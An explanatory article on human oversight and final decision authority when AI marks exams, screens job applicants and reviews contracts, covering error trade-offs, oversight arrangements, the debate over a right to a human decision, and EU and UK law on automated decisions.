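# Human oversight and final decision authority for AI in education, human resources and contract review

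## Preparing, evaluating and deciding: the three parts of a high-stakes review

A high-stakes review is an examination of a document or a person's record that ends in a decision with serious consequences, such as an exam grade, a rejected job application or a signed contract. Exam boards, employers and legal departments use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the reading and scoring in these reviews, but a person usually still takes the last step. "Human oversight" is a loose term for whatever that person does. "Final decision authority" is a narrower term for the power to make or change the final decision and the responsibility for it.

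A high-stakes review has three parts. *Preprocessing* prepares a case for judgement without rating it, for example by transcribing handwriting, extracting dates from a contract or sorting applications by vacancy. *Objective evaluation* checks or scores the case against criteria written beforehand, on which competent reviewers should largely agree. The *final decision* is the act that binds someone. Any mistake discovered later is then corrected.

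The division simplifies an older one from research on cockpits and control rooms. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In grading or hiring, the last two often happen with the same click, so it makes sense to treat them as one. The paper also warns that automation changes the work left to people as well as replacing some of it, which applies to every arrangement described below.

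Evaluations vary widely in how objective they can be. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Joanna Williamson's working paper for Ofqual, England's school qualifications regulator, distinguishes three kinds of mark scheme. An objective scheme names the single correct answer. A points-based scheme lists elements that each earn credit. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of performance, and the marker picks the best fit and then an exact mark within that level's range. Experts exercise nearly all their judgement on a multiple-choice question while writing it and its answer key, but much of the judgement on a long essay happens during marking. Two good examiners may therefore defend different marks for the same essay.

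### What makes a decision high-stakes

Under UK data protection law, a decision is "significant" if it affects someone's legal status or rights, or has an equivalent impact on their circumstances, behaviour or choices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates that law, gives this explanation in the *Introduction* to its 2026 report on automated hiring, *Recruitment rewired*. Recruitment decisions are likely to qualify. The same decision can be significant for one person and trivial for another. The ICO's example is a frozen bank account, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reports in *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

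The legal definition protects individuals, so it leaves out most commercial contracts, where the party that stands to lose is a company. A simpler test for all of these cases is whether a wrong decision would cause somebody a serious loss and how hard it would be to reverse. It also matters how much the decision relies on the machine's output. Williamson reports a consensus among testing researchers that an exam board needs stronger evidence for an automated mark that stands alone than for one that only checks a human marker.

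### An exam essay, a job application and a supplier contract

Most candidates in England still write their exams by hand, and the exam board scans the scripts. An AI marking system therefore receives a scanned essay, the question and the mark scheme. Preprocessing turns the handwriting into text, but Williamson notes that newer recognition software built on language models may replace a word on the page with a more common one, or "correct" an error the student made. The marking system would then score text that differs from what the student wrote. The system outputs a mark, and the exam board remains responsible for the result. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole means of determining a student's mark.

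A student whose mark is too low may lose a university place. The board can re-mark the script after results come out, but the place may be gone by then. Marks that are too high harm other candidates and, in the long run, the qualification itself, because its value depends on public confidence. One flawed mark can also cast doubt on many others. Williamson asks whether people must re-mark every response if a checker finds a mark that nobody can explain.

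The main pressure in hiring is the number of applications. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Its system takes in CVs, answers to screening questions, test results and sometimes interview transcripts, and produces a fit score, a number or colour that rates how well each applicant matches the job. A hiring manager may then choose whom to interview. In other firms, the system may reject anyone below a set score before a recruiter can look at their application, as the ICO explains to applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

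When an automated system rejects a suitable applicant without an interview, it harms the applicant, and the employer loses a good worker without knowing it. UK applicants can challenge an automated rejection and ask for a human to review it. But they must first know that a machine rejected them, and a successful challenge may come after someone else has taken the job.

In the contract case, a supplier sends back a company's standard purchasing terms with changes. Topollai, Dimlioglu and colleagues (2025) worked on such edits with Con Edison, a New York utility, in *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. Preprocessing extracts the facts. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), for instance, tests software that fills in 26 common fields from whole contracts. Evaluation compares the clauses with the company's playbook, its written list of preferred, acceptable and unacceptable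 terms.

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks non-disclosure agreements, which oblige the parties to keep information secret, against a playbook. One illustrative rule requires information disclosed aloud to be confirmed in writing within ten days, so a clause that allows thirty breaks it. The system reports the clause, the severity of the problem, an explanation and a suggested remedy. A qualified person is meant to read this report before anyone negotiates or approves the contract, and whoever has authority to sign makes the final decision. A missed clause harms the company bound by it, while a false alarm wastes time and may damage goodwill. The company can fix a mistake with another round of edits before signing, but afterwards it generally needs the other side's consent.

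### Rules, trained models and language models

The simplest systems apply fixed rules written by a person. A rule might award one mark if the answer is "oxygen", or reject an applicant who has no right to work in the country. Even for the first rule, an examiner must decide beforehand whether a misspelling or the chemical symbol earns the mark. Fixed rules give the same result every time and anyone can inspect them, but they work badly in cases their writer did not foresee.

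Other systems learn from past human decisions. Developers train a model on thousands of marked essays until its marks come close to the examiners'. Older models combine features that people chose, such as a measure of vocabulary. Deep neural networks, which pass the text through many layers of calculation, form their own features, which even their designers cannot readily interpret. A model can agree closely with human marks without measuring the right thing. If long essays tend to earn high marks, for example, it can use length to predict the mark without assessing the argument.

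Such models also learn any errors in the decisions they are trained on. Topollai and colleagues had few examples labeled by experts, so they derived labels from past negotiations. They labeled a clause unacceptable if negotiators had edited it, and acceptable if it departed from the template but negotiators had left it alone. This shortcut is sensible, but it labels a bad clause acceptable if a lawyer overlooked it.

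The third type is the large language model, which learns to predict the next fragment of text from a very large amount of writing and can then follow instructions in ordinary language. An examiner can give it a mark scheme and an essay and ask for a mark, without first training it on marked essays. This is a major advantage for English exam boards, which write new questions for each session and rarely reuse them. However, the model may give the same essay different marks on different runs. Malik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, the same contracts and policies ten times, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. When instructed directly to judge compliance, it was right 76.1% of the time on a single run, but right on all ten runs for only 69.1% of the questions.

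Designers can combine the types. In PolicyGuard, the language model does the preprocessing by answering only narrow true-or-false questions, such as whether a clause sets a deadline of ten days or less. A fixed rule then does the evaluation, working out whether the clause complies. Accuracy rose to 93.4% on a single run and 92.1% on all ten runs.

### Two kinds of error

A system that sorts cases can make two kinds of error. In a *false acceptance*, it lets through a case it should have stopped, such as an unsuitable applicant or a harmful clause. In a *false rejection*, it stops a case it should have let through. Essays are marked on a scale, so an error there means too many or too few marks, but an error that moves an essay across a grade boundary is also a false acceptance or a false rejection.

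The *threshold* is the score at which the treatment of a case changes. If an employer rejects everyone who scores below 60, raising the threshold to 70 will keep more unsuitable people from being interviewed, but it will also reject more people who are suitable. Unless the scores separate the two groups perfectly, no threshold removes both errors, so someone has to decide which is worse. The employer finds out at interview which people it wrongly accepted, but it doesn't find out which people it wrongly rejected, because they go elsewhere.

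A single accuracy figure can hide the trade-off between missed problems and false warnings. In the five contracts that Malik and colleagues examined, most policies raised no problem, so a checker that declared every clause compliant would have scored 86.5% on average while catching nothing. GPT-4.1 with a direct instruction did catch problems, but scored only 75.8%. *Recall*, the share of real problems that a tool finds, and *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct, measure the two sides of the trade-off separately. On one of the contracts, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 82.3% and a precision of 31.6%, which means it found about four in five of the real problems, but roughly two out of three of its warnings were false.

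A *confidence score* is the system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be right. It is separate from a mark, so an essay can receive a low mark with high confidence. If the estimates are well calibrated, about nine in ten outputs with a confidence of 90% are correct. Williamson explains that a language model's built-in figure is often less reliable than this because it reflects how likely a word is to come next, not whether the resulting statement is true. By contrast, Topollai and colleagues found that their clause classifier's mistakes tended to fall among its low-confidence outputs, so a company could send those to a lawyer. Organisations need to test whether confidence scores are useful for each system and each task.

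### Four arrangements called "human in the loop"

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that people use "human in the loop" both for a worker who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test based on whether a decision would still be made if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if it would not, as when their approval is required. They are a switch if it would but they can step in and change it, as when they have a limited time to veto it.

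This is a good test, but gates can differ greatly. An examiner who reads an essay and decides on a mark is a gate, and so is one who clicks "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon. For practical purposes, there are four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case | Studies each case and reaches a result, perhaps with the AI's output as one input | No decision takes effect | Slow and expensive |
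| Approves every recommendation | Looks at the AI's result and confirms or changes it | No decision takes effect | Approval can become a habit |
| Sees selected cases | Handles only the cases that a routing rule sends | The other cases still go through | Errors among the other cases escape |
| Watches overall statistics | Monitors averages, error rates and differences between groups | Every case goes through | Harm to an individual shows late or never |

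This account of the weaknesses largely follows *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends combining the arrangements according to what is at stake. For example, a company might monitor statistics across all its contracts and have a lawyer decide on every one above a certain value. Similarly, an examiner and an AI system can mark the same essay separately, with a second examiner called in where they differ. Williamson points out that this avoids anchoring, where a mark already on the screen influences the next person's judgement.

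Timing matters most in the fourth arrangement, because someone who studies last month's rejections can improve next month's decisions but cannot help the people already turned away. Baum and Laux make an exception for organisations that hold results back until the check is complete. Exam boards publish on a fixed day, so a statistical check before then can still change a student's mark. Williamson leaves open whether such monitoring should count as human review.

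Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a cycle of monitoring, deciding and intervening, and treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that the same person can fill. A hiring manager who works with fit scores all day may also be expected to notice when the scores go wrong. Baum and Laux think this reduces the overseer's critical distance somewhat, and suggest adding an independent reviewer at another level of the organisation.

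### When a ranking becomes a decision

The three parts can merge without anyone planning it. In *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the ICO describes a tool that gives each candidate a fit score, rejects those below a minimum and ranks the rest. Managers interview from the top of the list. A manager then rejects the remaining candidates by hand without considering every application.

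In a hypothetical hiring round with 10,000 applicants, 4,000 fall below the minimum and 6,000 are ranked. Managers open only the top 500 files. A person sends rejections to the other 5,500, but nobody has weighed their applications, so the evaluation that ranked them was also the final decision. The ICO therefore treats these rejections as solely automated, like those of the 4,000 below the minimum. The same round also includes human decisions, because managers choose among the people they interview.

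Written procedures do not prevent this. In another of the ICO's cases, from *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager is trained to review every score and can see every candidate's answers in the software. The manager reviews the "green" candidates and some of the "amber" ones, but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The same can happen in contract review when a lawyer reads only the clauses that the software flagged and accepts the rest because it did not flag them.

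## Why people keep the final decision, and the case against it

If the ranking in that hiring round was accurate, and the applicants nobody considered were weaker than those who got interviews, it is harder to say what a human decision would have added. Defenders of human decisions usually give one of four reasons: somebody has to answer for the result, the person affected must be able to challenge it, written criteria never cover every case, and the public has to accept the outcome. All four support some role for people, but often a role other than deciding every case.

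### Someone has to answer for the result

The argument from accountability has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision can seriously harm someone, somebody must answer for it, which includes repairing the damage and taking the blame if the decision was careless.
2. Software cannot do this, since it has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose.
3. Therefore a person must make the decision.

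A person or an organisation must be responsible for the decision, but it doesn't follow that a person must make it. People are responsible for many things they did not personally do. An exam board is responsible for the marks on a multiple-choice paper even if a scanner awards them. A finance director could let software accept any supplier's contract edit worth less than £1,000 and still be responsible for the losses.

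The argument is stronger if we add that people can fairly answer only for what they control. This explains why it is wrong to put a manager's name on decisions the manager never examined. Williamson cites legal work by Tjong Tjin Tai, who argues that the AI is the decision-maker whenever its output takes effect automatically, even if an employee passes it on at the employer's instruction. That employee may take the blame for a mistake they had no real power to prevent.

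However, people can control a system without deciding individual cases. They can choose its threshold, test it on past decisions and switch it off. Accountability is therefore a good reason to give a person final decision authority, but it does little to justify having that person decide each case.

### Someone must be able to change it

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

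The argument from contestability generalises from cases like Taylor's. Every system makes mistakes, and the person affected often knows something that would reveal them. People are entitled to have such mistakes corrected. A system cannot take account of information it was not built to receive, so a human must be able to listen and change the result. In *Ofqual boss*, Bauckham (2026), Ofqual's chief regulator, similarly argues that public trust depends on students being able to challenge their exam marks, and that this becomes much harder when nobody can explain how an AI system arrived at them.

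Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that even Taylor's case justifies a general right to a human decision. People the system correctly refused will also appeal. Whether people appeal may depend more on their wealth and education than on the merit of their case, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell true stories from false ones. Wrongly reversing a refusal also does harm, because a benefit given to someone ineligible is not available to someone in need.

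Appeals can lower or raise the number of errors, depending on how many wrongful rejections the reviewer corrects and how many rightful ones the reviewer overturns. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who appeal, 20 were wrongly rejected and 80 were rightly rejected. A reviewer who spots 80% of the wrongful rejections corrects 16 mistakes. If the same reviewer also gives in to 10% of the other appellants, that adds 8 new mistakes, so total errors fall by 8. If the reviewer gives in to 25% of them, that adds 20, and total errors rise by 4.

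Huq would rather put the effort into auditing the system and improving its data, because correcting an error only for people who complain leaves it in place for everyone else. This argument is sound but incomplete, because an audit that improves next year's background checks does not help Taylor find a home. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) therefore propose an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to oversight of whole systems.

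Challenges to a decision also differ in what they can add. A job applicant may know that the software misread a foreign qualification. A student who asks for a re-mark usually has nothing to add to the script, so the second examiner gives another opinion based on the same facts. In both cases, the argument calls for human review only after a decision has been made and someone has disputed it.

### Cases that the criteria did not foresee

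The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because the professor nearly always goes on this day of the week. But the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

The general argument is that written criteria list a limited number of considerations, while real cases keep raising others. A system that applies the criteria as written will get some of these cases wrong. A person can notice when something unlisted matters and should therefore be able to override the system.

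Huq replies that lawmakers sometimes choose a rule to exclude other considerations. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour leaves much less to discuss than an instruction to "drive reasonably." By the same reasoning, a human reviewer can add little when marking against a multiple-choice answer key, but much more when applying a levels-based mark scheme or reviewing a contract clause that the playbook does not mention. Huq suspects that even open standards become predictable sub-rules after thousands of cases, but accepts that machine decisions are inappropriate where there is too little past data, where nobody can define what the system should predict, or where the decision has an ethical component.

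In practice, people too often think a case is an exception that justifies overriding the algorithm. Huq cites two studies in which probation officers could override a tool that estimated the risk of reoffending, and in both, the overrides made the predictions less accurate. Federal sentencing is a less clear example. From 2005 the US Supreme Court allowed judges to depart from sentencing guidelines that had worked like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. This doesn't prove that judges made more errors, since the guidelines may have been wrong to begin with. Still, it is hard to believe that judges were mostly responding to real differences between offenders when the sentence depended so much on which judge the offender got.

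Huq was writing about systems that learn from past data and take a fixed set of inputs, with no field for a broken leg. A language model can read about the leg in ordinary prose, along with anything else the applicant or supplier wants to explain. Whether it gives that information the right weight has to be tested, but we can no longer assume that only a person could take it in.

### Formulas against expert judgement

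The broken leg example was an exception in a book that mostly favoured formulas. Meehl compared two ways of making predictions from information about the same person. An expert can weigh up the information in their head, which psychologists call *holistic* (or clinical) judgement, or a formula can combine it in a fixed way, which they call *mechanical* judgement. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

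*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about health and human behaviour with mechanical predictions. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the remaining studies the two were about equal. The gap remained when the experts were more experienced, and it widened when they had information from interviews.

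*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which employers or universities had combined information about candidates either mechanically, using a formula, or holistically, using their own judgement. It compared the resulting predictions with later results at work or in education. For job performance, mechanical predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome and holistic predictions had one of 0.28, so they accounted for about 19% and 8% of the variation in performance respectively. Holistic judgement did worse even when the judges knew the job and the organisation well.

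This evidence is strong, but it covers only the step of combining information. People can still supply much of what goes into the formula, for example by rating each interview answer. Many of the formulas are also very simple, such as a weighted sum of test scores, so their success does not show that an elaborate AI product works. A method that accounts for 19% of the variation also leaves 81% unexplained.

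The evidence also concerns prediction, so it counts most against the hiring manager who looks at test results and interview ratings and goes with an overall impression. An employer is predicting how somebody will perform next year and can eventually find out. An examiner judges an essay that is already written, and a lawyer decides whether a clause is acceptable. There may be no later event that proves either of them right.

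### How consistent examiners are

In marking, the closest equivalent is evidence about whether examiners agree with one another. Most pupils in England take GCSE exams at about 16, and many who get a grade 3 in English, just below the pass grade of 4, have to retake the exam. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* reports on research published in August 2026, which suggests that many thousands of these pupils could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades.

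An earlier estimate in FE Week by Dennis Sherwood, who wrote a book on unreliable exam grades, helps to interpret such a number. Ofqual's reliability measure treats the senior examiner's grade as "definitive". On that measure, only about 61% of the 120,026 grade 3s awarded in 2022 were definitive, leaving 46,810 that were not. Sherwood estimates that about half of those pupils should have had a grade 4 and the other half a grade 2, so for every pupil who wrongly failed, roughly one other got a higher grade than the senior examiner would have given.

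Sherwood also points to the results of formal reviews of marking. In figures from December 2025, 37.3% of GCSE reviews and 44.3% of AS and A level reviews found and corrected an error, but 97.1% of all marks were not reviewed. Schools tend to request a review when a mark looks wrong or falls just short of a grade boundary, so the error rate among unreviewed marks is probably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

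Expertise may also matter less than people expect. *The effect of marker background and training on the quality of marking* (Meadows and Billington, 2010) compared examiners, trainee teachers and undergraduates who marked GCSE English. The groups were equally accurate overall. The examiners were more consistent than the undergraduates but no more so than the trainee teachers, and some undergraduates marked as well as the best examiners.

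The e-Assessment Association, a membership body that includes technology providers, points out in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that exam boards use double marking and moderation because examiners get tired and drift from the standard. The association thinks Ofqual should ask whether AI can improve on this process, not whether it is perfect. It describes a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, with low-confidence responses sent to people.

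The association is right about the comparison, but its 91% agreement rate comes without one. That rate would be impressive for long essays but poor for one-word answers. To interpret it, readers need to know the type of question and how often human markers matched the same benchmark.

### Which errors the public will accept

Williamson reports an explanation from the assessment researcher Paul Newton for why people put up with human marking despite its unreliability. Qualifications rest on an implicit agreement that students take the same exams and society gives better opportunities to those who show more competence. This agreement rejects other ways of distributing opportunities, such as bribery and family connections. Bias breaks it because, like them, bias favours some candidates for reasons unrelated to competence, whereas any candidate could be unlucky enough to get a harsh examiner.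 Newton concludes that the public therefore tolerates random error more readily than bias.

This supports an argument from legitimacy, which holds that a person should determine the marks. A qualification is worth something only while students, universities and employers trust it, and they trust trained examiners but would not trust a machine, even an accurate one. Bauckham comes close to this view, writing that a marking system might be "technically perfect" and still fail if people do not know how it works or who is responsible for its mistakes.

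Newton's distinction gives some reason to fear AI errors more than an equal number of human ones. An examiner who dislikes informal prose affects only the scripts they mark. If one model marks every script and has the same bias, every candidate who writes informally loses marks. Bauckham cites a study by Johnson and Zhang in which a scoring algorithm appeared to treat racial and ethnic groups differently.

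But Newton explains what people tolerate, and a pupil who has to spend another year on GCSE English suffers just as much whether the cause was bad luck or bias. Examiners can also be biased, and some of a language model's errors are random, since its marks can vary between runs. Newton's argument therefore supports using whichever process is less biased, and an exam board can only find that out by testing both.

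The claim that people would not trust a machine can also be tested, and the evidence is mixed. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which a grader based on GPT-4 assessed introductory computing students' explanations of short pieces of code. The researchers told 81 students how the grader worked and how accurate it had been, and told another 74 only that it was an AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, the informed group rated the grader's accuracy at 0.90 on average, compared with 0.59 in the other group. But the information did not make students more willing to let it grade them on a test. Both groups were already fairly open to that, though the exercise itself earned them only a little extra credit.

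Deferring to public opinion can also do harm. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who then chose where to look found defective pipes far less often. Regulators have to deal with public distrust, but in Flint, yielding to it left more defective pipes in the ground.

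### The debate over a right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Legal scholars disagree about whether any principle justifies such a right.

One possible reason to leave the final decision to a person is dignity, since many people feel that a machine's judgement reduces them to a number. Huq points out that a rushed official who ranks you in a few minutes can also be degrading, and may dislike you. For some people, an impersonal system would be less humiliating than airing their failings in front of a powerful stranger. Huq concludes that people are owed a "well-calibrated machine decision" from a system that has sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better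 Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Coglianese mentions eBay's automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

Huq and Coglianese write mainly about government decisions. Their case applies only partly to employers and exam boards, because a rejected applicant usually has fewer procedural protections than a welfare claimant.

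Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the assumption that human judgement is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Williamson reports that Zerilli and colleagues accuse critics of demanding better explanations from AI than from people, whose reasoning is also hard to inspect. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure objects that this compares the machine with a lone individual, whereas judges and examiners work inside institutions that train them, monitor them and correct their mistakes. This is a fair objection to replacing an exam board with a model, but a much weaker one to using a model within the board, under the same monitoring.

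In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that this right has "failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. Adam-Prassl proposes involving people before, after and above the automated process so that they can shape it and contest its results, and does not support Huq's alternative, a right to a better machine decision.

### What greater accuracy would change

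If an AI marker made half as many errors as human examiners and showed no bias against any group, the fear of mistakes would be a reason to use it. Unforeseen cases would matter less, because a system with that record must already handle most of them. Students would still need a way to contest the remaining errors, though a human reviewer might add more errors than they removed.

Other reasons would be unaffected. Somebody would still have to answer for the results, and a student might still be owed a hearing even if it rarely changed the mark. People would also have to choose what the system should aim at. Greater accuracy can't settle that choice, because there is no right answer to how much originality should count in an essay, or how much legal risk a company should accept for a cheaper supplier. Legitimacy is an intermediate case, since a good record may win trust slowly or not at all.

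Ofqual's position on academic judgement is harder to classify. Williamson defines academic judgement as a cognitive activity directed at someone else's thinking, and thinks no AI system exercised it at the time of writing, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI and other companies have since released more capable models.

If academic judgement is an ability, the claim may already be out of date, and an exam board would have to test newer models on its own questions to find out. If it instead requires real understanding that no performance could demonstrate, better models will never meet the requirement. Ofqual would then need to explain why a student should care whether the marker has that understanding, and the most likely explanations are accountability and public trust.

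## What the law requires of automated decisions about students, workers and applicants

Most European and US laws on automated decisions let an organisation automate a decision about a student, worker or applicant, but give that person some way to find out about it or object. Legislators have mostly adopted neither an unqualified right to a human decision nor Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision. The laws differ in which decisions they cover and in how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. They also take effect at different times, and as of December 2026 several of the most important duties do not yet apply.

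### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties on the high-risk ones. Annex III lists high-risk uses. In education, these are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. In recruitment, they are targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. For people already in work, they are deciding on promotion, dismissal or terms of work, allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers. The list therefore covers systems that mark essays and systems that give applicants a fit score.

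Article 6(3) exempts many tools that only do preprocessing. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. The Act's introductory recitals mention software that turns unstructured data into structured data, finds duplicates among a large number of applications, or checks a teacher's past grades for departures from the teacher's usual pattern. The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants therefore stays high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision.

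This is sensible for most preparatory work, but a transcription tool can still do harm. The handwriting software Williamson describes may "correct" a student's error and so change the mark, even though it doesn't evaluate the work. Exam boards do not yet have final guidance on such cases. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final version.

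Article 14 concerns the design of high-risk systems, so it binds the *provider*, the company that develops the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when other available evidence shows it is wrong;
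- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case; and
- interrupt it safely.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to do all these things, but it does not require anyone to look at each mark or application before the result takes effect. It comes close only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Users of those systems generally may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The drafters evidently knew how to require human confirmation of each case, but they did not do so for exams or jobs.

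Article 26 of the EU AI Act binds the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a school or an employer. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell individuals when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

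Suppose a European school uses AI to mark an essay and a student gets a poor grade. Once these duties apply, the student can find out that the school used AI and may be able to get an explanation. The school must have a competent person oversee the system, but the AI Act does not entitle the student to have a teacher mark the essay.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start for schools and employers on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. In its recitals, the legislators explain that the technical standards and the national bodies that would supervise compliance were late. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply before anyone had settled how they could show that they did.

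The amendment also weakened Article 4, which since February 2025 had required organisations to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Organisations now have to "support the development of AI literacy", and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it in any individual. Article 26 requires the people assigned to oversight to be competent, but that duty has been postponed until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act sets no firm standard of competence for a recruiter who checks fit scores.

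The amendment left the Act's existing prohibitions in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. One of them bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, including software that is supposed to detect an applicant's enthusiasm from their face.

Some older systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. Under the original Act, a system already on the market at the start date was covered only once its design changed significantly, except that public authorities had to make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives vendors some reason to sell a system early and then avoid significant design changes.

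### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is currently the main EU rule on automated decisions about individuals. An organisation may take a significant, solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the individual, EU or national law authorises it, or the individual explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the individual obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, attributes an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions of this kind.

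Employers can sometimes use the contract exception. In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need full automation to sift out the irrelevant ones. Consent is a weaker basis because an applicant who wants the job is hardly free to refuse.

The GDPR also applies to exams. In Nowak (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. An automated grade can therefore fall under Article 22 if it significantly affects the candidate, as a grade that decides university entry surely does.

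Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely takes the decision, so companies could try to avoid it if one produced a score automatically and another employed someone to act on it. The Court ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a probability and that the lender had made the decision.

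The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also noted that, on SCHUFA's reading, Article 22 would not apply to the agency because the lender made the decision. The lender could not explain the score because it would not know how the agency had calculated it, so the applicant could not get an explanation from either company.

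The same reasoning could apply to an employer that buys fit scores from a vendor. If 1,000 applicants score below 60 and the recruiter interviews two of them, the score has determined nearly every outcome, and a court could well find that the vendor made the decision. If the recruiter interviews 200, the score was probably one of several considerations. The Court set no percentage, so cases between these two remain uncertain.

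An employer that runs its own scoring system already has the information that the lender lacked, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. The only question is whether the recruiter was really involved in the decision.

### What an explanation must contain

People can contest an automated decision effectively only if they know what it was based on. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The credit company, citing trade secrecy, would not properly explain its assessment.

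The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side.

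A rejected applicant might be told that two more years of experience would have raised their score above the threshold. This is more useful than a list of everything the system considered, because the applicant may know that the software overlooked two years they spent working abroad. Such an explanation is easy to produce for a fixed formula but harder for a language model. An employer can change one fact in the application and run the model again, but if the score varies between identical runs, the employer must repeat the test many times to tell whether that fact made the difference. Asking the model why it gave the score is easier, but the answer may not describe how the model reached it.

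### The choice that UK law now offers

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. Parliament replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO, quoted by Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards."

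Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. For employers, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, this means a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

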